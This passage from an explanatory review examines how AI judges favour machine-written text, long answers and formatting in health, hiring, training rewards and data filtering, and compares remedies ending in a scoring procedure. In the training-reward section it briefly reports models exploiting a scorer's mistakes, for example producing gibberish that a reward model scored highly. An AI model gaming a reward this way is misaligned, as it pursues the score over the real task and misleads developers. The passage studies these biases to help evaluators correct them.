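GPT-5's and Gemini's ratings differ by 2.87 in log-odds, more than the shift for GPT-4's product descriptions, though ratings and pairwise choices are only loosely comparable. If Gemini scored a model's answers and clinicians scored a doctor's, the model would have a large advantage even if neither Gemini nor the clinicians preferred machine text. A pass mark chosen for one judge can't be reused with another, and may not suit the same judge in another language. GPT-5 scored more harshly and MedGemma, a medical model, more leniently when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

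Judges also differed in ways that could reorder the models they rate. They were instructed to ignore length, but an answer one standard deviation longer had 3.38 times the odds of a higher rating from Gemini, 2.57 times from Claude, and only 1.20 times from GPT-5 and the clinicians. A model that writes longer answers would therefore tend to rank higher with Gemini as judge than with GPT-5.

The clinicians also preferred answers by fellow clinicians, which had 2.65 times the odds of a higher rating. This effect was larger than any AI judge's preference for its own model family. Williams and colleagues call it a bias, though the clinicians may also have valued local knowledge that the models lacked. Either way, some of the gap between AI judges and human readers in other studies may come from the readers' preference for human text. The study's comparison of model families doesn't show how each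 AI judge treated machine text as a whole, but its ratings are public, so researchers could calculate the difference of differences.

### Screening job applicants

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested nine models on 2,245 résumés that people wrote before chatbots became common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose between its own summary and the human one. GPT-4o chose its own about 99% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 98%. The smallest Llama had almost no preference.

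Some of this preference may be for content. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and critical thinking, while the models' versions give the person's degree and languages. The judges saw only the summaries, so the machine versions gave them more information. Xu, Li and Jiang therefore ran a second experiment in which models could only polish the human summary, without adding or removing claims. GPT-4o chose its own version about 90% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 96%.

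Better wording could still explain part of that. In the first version of the experiment, three people compared 30 pairs of summaries for each of three models. Each model consistently chose its own summary even when the people preferred the human-written one.

These results show self-preference, because no model had to choose between a person's summary and another model's. When the study compared summaries from two models, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's over its own about 70% of the time. If its preferences combine as Elo ratings do, it would choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over human ones more than 99% of the time. The study didn't test this, but the extrapolation suggests that self-preference was not the only reason GPT-4o chose against the human summaries.

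Xu, Li and Jiang also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, 30 times each. In every run, five candidates each appeared twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the judge, and the judge chose four of the ten entries. They report that candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting.

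That wording may understate the result, because the chart plots the machine percentage minus the human percentage. If these percentages are shares of the shortlist, a gap of 60 points means 80% of it was machine-written and 20% human-written, so machine summaries were four times as likely to be shortlisted. A gap of 23 points would make them 1.6 times as likely.

Newer work suggests that the choice of chatbot also matters. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) had models write cover letters of 350 to 400 words from a CV and a job advertisement, and reports that evaluators favoured some models' letters regardless of the candidate's quality. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed how résumés looked and read without changing the candidate's competence. In one part of its data, polishing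 the prose with AI was among the changes that most often reversed a model's decision. A reversal can help or hurt the applicant, so this is evidence of sensitivity to machine prose, but not necessarily of a preference for it. No one knows how many real applicants have lost interviews this way.

### Judges as a training reward

Developers also use judges to train models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common method compares each score with the group's average:

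$$S_i - \bar{S} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (b_i - \bar{b})$$

The model wrote every answer in the group, so a bonus for machine text in general cancels here too, and the model learns nothing from it. But the model can learn any feature that earns one of its answers a larger bonus than another. If the judge overrates lists, for example, training produces more lists. The model's prose may then move further from human prose and closer to what judges reward. Liu, Iter and colleagues warned about this feedback loop in *G-Eval*.

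A panel of judges doesn't prevent this if its members share the bias. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026; not the markdown study with the same main title) trained models on the combined scores of several judges, and its ethics statement warns that these models inherit such biases.

Experiments have shown that training can exploit a scorer's mistakes. *Writing-Zero* (2025) used two kinds of scorer to train a Qwen model to write. Early runs with a reward model that gave each text a single number produced unreadable gibberish, while training with a judge that compared texts in pairs raised the model's WritingBench score from 6.89 to 8.29. The gibberish was nothing like polished chatbot prose, so this failure isn't evidence that a preference for machine text reinforces itself, a claim that still rests only on argument.

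### Judges that filter training data

A general bonus for machine text doesn't cancel out when judges select training data, because they compare human writing with machine writing. Developers score web pages and keep those above a cut-off. Scoring billions of pages with a large model would cost too much, so they train a small classifier to predict the large model's scores or to separate examples of good and bad text.

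A classifier could learn to favour machine text from its training examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained one on 200,000 "good" documents, of which the model Mixtral had written 190,000. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated highly. All 200,000 "bad" documents were web pages with low ratings. A classifier could separate the two sets partly by recognising Mixtral's prose. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a similar design for another filter, DCLM, which used model-written instruction data as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. These designs could produce a bias, but they don't establish that one arose.

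Some measurements are consistent with such a bias. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a quality scorer gave web documents an average of 3.28, compared with 4.26 for versions rephrased by a model and 4.19 for versions reformatted by a model. A cut-off of 4 would therefore admit the average rewritten document but exclude the average original. However, the researchers had trained the rewriting model with a reward for quality, so a higher score was the goal, and the new versions may really have been clearer.

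*It's All Training* (2026) used a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings to score the educational value of six text collections. The researchers' own synthetic collection had the highest average, 2.23 out of 5. The researchers scored only 100 documents from each collection, and the subject matter may have differed as much as the prose.

The most direct test found no general advantage for machine text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, with comments that 35 models wrote on the same videos. The researchers joined the comments into longer documents and passed them through standard filters, partly modelled on GneissWeb's. The filters kept the most text from two sources: people, and a mixture of models that each wrote about a different aspect of the video. A quality classifier put most of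 the less varied machine text in its middle tier and spread the human text more widely across its tiers.

Differences in variety partly explain this result, because some of the filters remove near-duplicates and a single model tends to repeat itself. YouTube comments also differ greatly from the textbook-like prose that these filters select, so machine text may still have an advantage over human text in encyclopedic or instructional writing.

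If filters favour machine prose, the next model's training data will contain more of it, and such prose will be more predictable to that model. On the perplexity theory, the model would then favour machine prose more strongly as a judge. Each step is plausible, but no one has measured the effect of the full loop.

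## What reduces the preference?

Several remedies reduce a judge's preference for its own text, long answers or formatting. It is mostly unknown whether they also reduce its preference for machine-written text over human-written text, because the main experiments compared one model's text with another's. The most direct remedy is to correct the judge's scores using a sample of texts that people have also scored, but this works only if the sample includes human-written texts.

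### Dropping self-judgments and adding judges

An evaluator can remove self-preference by discarding each judge's scores for its own text, as Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues did with summaries. Using a panel of judges only reduces it. Neither step removes a preference that every judge shares. In this invented example, readers who aren't told the source give all four texts a 7, while each judge adds 1 point to any machine text and a further 0.6 to its own. Discarding the judges' scores for their own texts removes the 0.6 but leaves the 1 point.

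| | A's text | B's text | C's text | Human's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Judge B | 8.0 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Judge C | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Panel average | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Average without self-judgments | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Blind readers | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The panel reduces the self-preference from 0.6 points to 0.2, and excluding judges' ratings of their own text removes it. The machine texts still score one point higher than the human texts, and adding more such judges would not remove that lead.

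Panels also cancel fewer random errors than their size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither result is about machine text in particular, but both suggest that a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

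Choosing a different judge can reduce the preference more than adding judges. *Judging the Judges* measured five judges' preference for markdown as the share of pairs in which a judge picked the formatted version minus the share in which it picked plain prose. The preference ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and averaged 0.53, so a panel of all five would favour markdown far more than GPT-4o does alone. But GPT-4o's low figure averages opposite preferences, for markdown on factual questions (+0.40) and for plain prose on creative writing (−0.45).

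### Hiding the author's name

Removing names, and filenames that reveal the source, takes almost no effort. Subtracting an average label effect afterwards would be a poor substitute, because the effect depends on the document. In an earlier study by Popov, Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival's model, while Gemini scored another text 0.28 points lower when the label named a rival's model.

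Hiding authorship labels doesn't reduce a preference for machine-written text. It may even raise that text's win rate, since an AI label lowered the win rate in most experiments.

### Adjusting for length

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, calculate it in four steps:

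1. They collect the judge's verdicts on a model's 805 answers and the difference in length between each answer and the reference answer.
2. They fit a regression that predicts each verdict from the model's strength, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction.
3. They set the length difference to zero and predict every verdict again.
4. They average the new predictions.

The regression is

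$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta L / s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the reference model, $\Delta L$ is the length difference and $s$ is its standard deviation. The coefficient $\phi$ captures how strongly length sways the verdict, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty affects this model. The tanh function flattens large differences, so going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,000 to 1,100.

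Suppose the strength and difficulty terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59%. If the answer and reference were the same length, the chance would be $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%.

The adjustment made the leaderboard harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with human voting on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with a p-value of 0.07 the rise could be due to chance. Some manipulation is still possible. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's adjusted rate between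 23% and 29% by asking the model for responses of different lengths.

A person who entered AlpacaEval would probably gain little from this method. People's answers are usually much shorter than a chatbot's, so there would be few pairs of similar length for estimating the effect of length alone. Dubois and colleagues also discourage large values of $\phi$, to stop developers from cutting short the answers their model does badly on so that the losses are attributed to length. When the cause of a loss is unclear, the regression therefore tends to attribute it to the entrant's quality rather than to length. Even a perfect length adjustment would not remove any bonus for machine wording.

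### Adjusting for style on arena boards

Chatbot Arena makes a similar adjustment to its visitors' votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post that first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), add four features to the formula that turns votes into ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' strengths, $z$ lists the differences in length, headers, bold type and lists, and $\gamma$ contains their weights. The length difference in $z$ is divided by the combined length of the two answers, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against 20 as 0.33.

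With length and formatting included in the formula, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had the largest effect and formatting a minor one. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. An evaluator could fit the same formula to an AI judge's verdicts, but the formula would correct only for the features it includes.

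Both adjustments can remove real differences in quality. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and often better, and a regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) found that length affects win rates through the amount of information in an answer, which a reader may have good reason to want. It proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. To compare human and machine text this way, researchers can ask the model to match the human word count, as Laurito and colleagues did for abstracts. The comparison then leaves out anything the model would have added with more space.

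### Changing the prompt

*Judging the Judges*, a study from April 2026 by an independent researcher, offers the broadest comparison of ways to run a judge. It tested five judges for position bias, for preferences for length and formatting, and for favouring particular models. It then compared nine strategies, counting a plain prompt as one. The main alternatives were:

- showing each pair in both orders and calling a tie if the verdict changed;
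- scoring five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, before choosing;
- reasoning step by step before choosing;
- combining all three.

Other strategies included a majority vote of three runs, a panel of different models and a reference answer. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Criteria | Step by step | Combined |
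|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined prompt clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash, and both gains remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about whether a third gain does too.

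With the combined prompt, Claude agreed with people 11.5 points more often, but its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Some of Gemini Flash's gain in agreement may come from calling more ties, since its share of ties rose from 4% to 16%, closer to the 24% that people called. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks good. The combined prompt lowered Llama's accuracy on that benchmark from 66.5% to 53.5%.

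Step-by-step reasoning worked best overall. It reduced the markdown preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, and raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. However, it also moved GPT-4o from almost no preference between padded and short answers to a preference of 0.26 for the padded ones. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every judge.

The two readers in the study's markdown check were the author and a volunteer. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the 30 pairs, so their choices were close to random. The study excluded another volunteer, who had picked the first answer every time. Models wrote every text in the study's own bias tests, so those tests can't show whether any prompt reduces a preference for machine text over human text.

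The combined prompt adds little cost. It requires two calls per pair, at about $0.001 per evaluation with Gemini Flash and $0.015 with Claude.

### Rubrics and instructions to ignore style

A detailed rubric may direct a judge's attention from prose to content. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges compare answers on separate dimensions instead of giving one overall verdict, and self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. They measured self-preference as how often a judge picked its own answer from a pair of roughly equal quality, minus a baseline from comparisons that left out the judge's own answers. Subtracting the baseline deliberately removes general preferences about style, so the result doesn't show whether the method reduces the preference for machine-written text.

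Judges also don't always follow a rubric. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave a small Qwen model 493 pairs of medical answers, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. The verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of the tests may have been faulty, because another small model wrote the paired answers and the reversed criteria. A stronger judge would probably do better. Even so, an evaluator should check that verdicts respond to the rubric before relying on the rubric.

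The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. *Judging the Judges* recommends either this or giving both texts the same formatting, but tested neither. The evidence on length is discouraging. The judges in the Rwandan health study were told to ignore length, but Gemini and Claude still rated longer answers much higher. AlpacaEval's designers reworded an existing prompt to weaken the preference for long answers. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, a GPT-4 judge using the new prompt picked the longer answer 68% of the time, compared with 64% for people.

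### Rewriting both texts in one style

If a model rewrites the human text and the machine text in the same plain style, the judge has fewer differences in style to reward. In *Beyond the Surface*, this kind of rewriting more than halved one judge's self-preference, but the experiment included no human text.

The rewriting has to leave the content unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. A model may correct a person's mistake, drop a seemingly minor detail or add a point of its own, as happened when one model polished a peer review. Someone has to check a sample of the rewritten texts against the originals. Rewriting also removes whatever was good about the original prose. That may be acceptable for medical advice or a product listing, but it would defeat the purpose of judging a story, and in a school essay the prose is part of what the student is learning. Removing only headings, bullets and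 bold type is safer, but it doesn't change the wording.

### Retraining the judge

Developers can also train a judge on examples chosen so that style does not predict quality. When Zhang and colleagues removed lists from a reward model's training data, its preference for lists disappeared. To reduce machine-text preference, the examples would have to include plain human texts rated above polished machine ones.

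The training examples would also need to include cases where the machine text deserves to win. If human text won every time, the judge could learn to detect machine text and mark it down. People, rather than AI judges, should choose the winners. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found that training a model on biased answers that judges had scored highly made it significantly worse. Using people makes retraining expensive, and retraining works only on models that the evaluator can train.

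### Correcting the scores with human marks

Instead of changing the judge, an evaluator can measure its error and subtract it. People mark a random sample of the texts without knowing who wrote them. The evaluator then calculates how far the judge's scores exceed theirs on machine texts ($e_M$) and on human texts ($e_H$). If the judge puts machine texts ahead by $D$ points over the whole collection, the corrected lead is

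$$D - (e_M - e_H)$$

The part in brackets is how far the judge's scores exceed people's on machine texts, minus how far they exceed people's on human texts. Suppose a judge scores a thousand machine texts an average of 1.1 points above a thousand human ones. In a sample of 50 texts of each kind, its scores exceed people's by 0.9 points on machine texts and 0.2 on human texts. The part in brackets is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the corrected lead is 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4 points.

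A small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If the judge's excess typically varies by about one point from text to text, the standard error with 50 texts of each kind is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.2$$

The true lead could then be from about 0 to 0.8. With 200 texts of each kind, the range narrows to about 0.2 to 0.6.

This method corrects for every cause of the preference, including unknown ones. It fails if all the marked texts come from models, because $e_H$ is then missing. The sample OpenAI used to check its HealthBench grader and the one used for HREF both have this gap. The correction also adds the human readers' own tastes, including any preference for writing they recognise as human. It corrects each group's average score, not the scores of individual texts. To correct one applicant's score, a school or employer would have to know whether a model wrote the application,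 and they often don't.

Human judgments cost far more than an AI judge's. In AlpacaEval, 1,000 comparisons cost about $300 with crowd workers and about $14 with the GPT-4 judge. At the crowd workers' rate, having three people judge each of 100 short texts would cost about $90. Experts reading long documents would cost many times more.

### Checking a judge against experts

People disagree with one another, which limits how closely a judge can agree with them. An evaluator needs to know this limit before trusting a judge. The leave-one-out ceiling is an estimate of this limit, found by comparing each expert's ratings with the average of the other experts' ratings, then averaging the results. A judge reaches the ceiling when it matches the experts about as closely as they match each other.

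In *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues (2026) had eight experts rate 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. A panel of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, reached a correlation of 0.87, above the ceiling of 0.82.

Baumgärtel and colleagues don't conclude that the panel was more reliable than an expert. They used the median of three judges, which is less noisy than one person's rating. The task was also easy, because two of the four models rated were very good and two were very bad. On fluency, for example, the good ones averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the bad ones 3.7 and 2.2. Agreement was much lower among summaries by the same model.

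The panel hardly distinguished the four qualities either. Its ratings correlated almost as strongly with the experts' ratings of the other three qualities (0.85) as with their ratings of the same quality (0.87). The Anthropic judge favoured its own family by 0.30 points, but taking the median reduced this preference.

Like AlpacaEval's agreement figures, this result can't rule out a preference for machine-written text, because models or older software produced all 80 summaries. The experts and judges saw the highlights written by each paper's authors only as a reference. If both groups had also rated human-written summaries blind, their average scores would have shown whether the judges favoured machine-written text more than the experts did.

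### A procedure for scoring human and machine text together

1. Decide whose opinion the judge stands in for, and whether the quality of the prose should count. If only content matters, put every text into the same plain style and check that the facts survived.
2. Remove names, filenames and remarks that identify the writer. Where possible, ask the models for texts about as long as the human ones.
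3. Choose a judge from a developer whose models wrote none of the texts. Have it reason before deciding, and show each pair in both orders.
4. Pick a random sample with at least 50 human and 50 machine texts. Have two or more suitable readers mark each text blind.
5. Calculate the judge's excess over the readers for each group and the difference between the two, with its margin of error. Repeat the comparison for texts that the readers marked alike, in case the judge compresses its ratings, and separately for second-language writers.
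6. Correct the group averages and publish both versions. If the scores decide who gets a place, have people read every text near the cut-off.
7. Repeat the check whenever the judge, the prompt or the writing models change.
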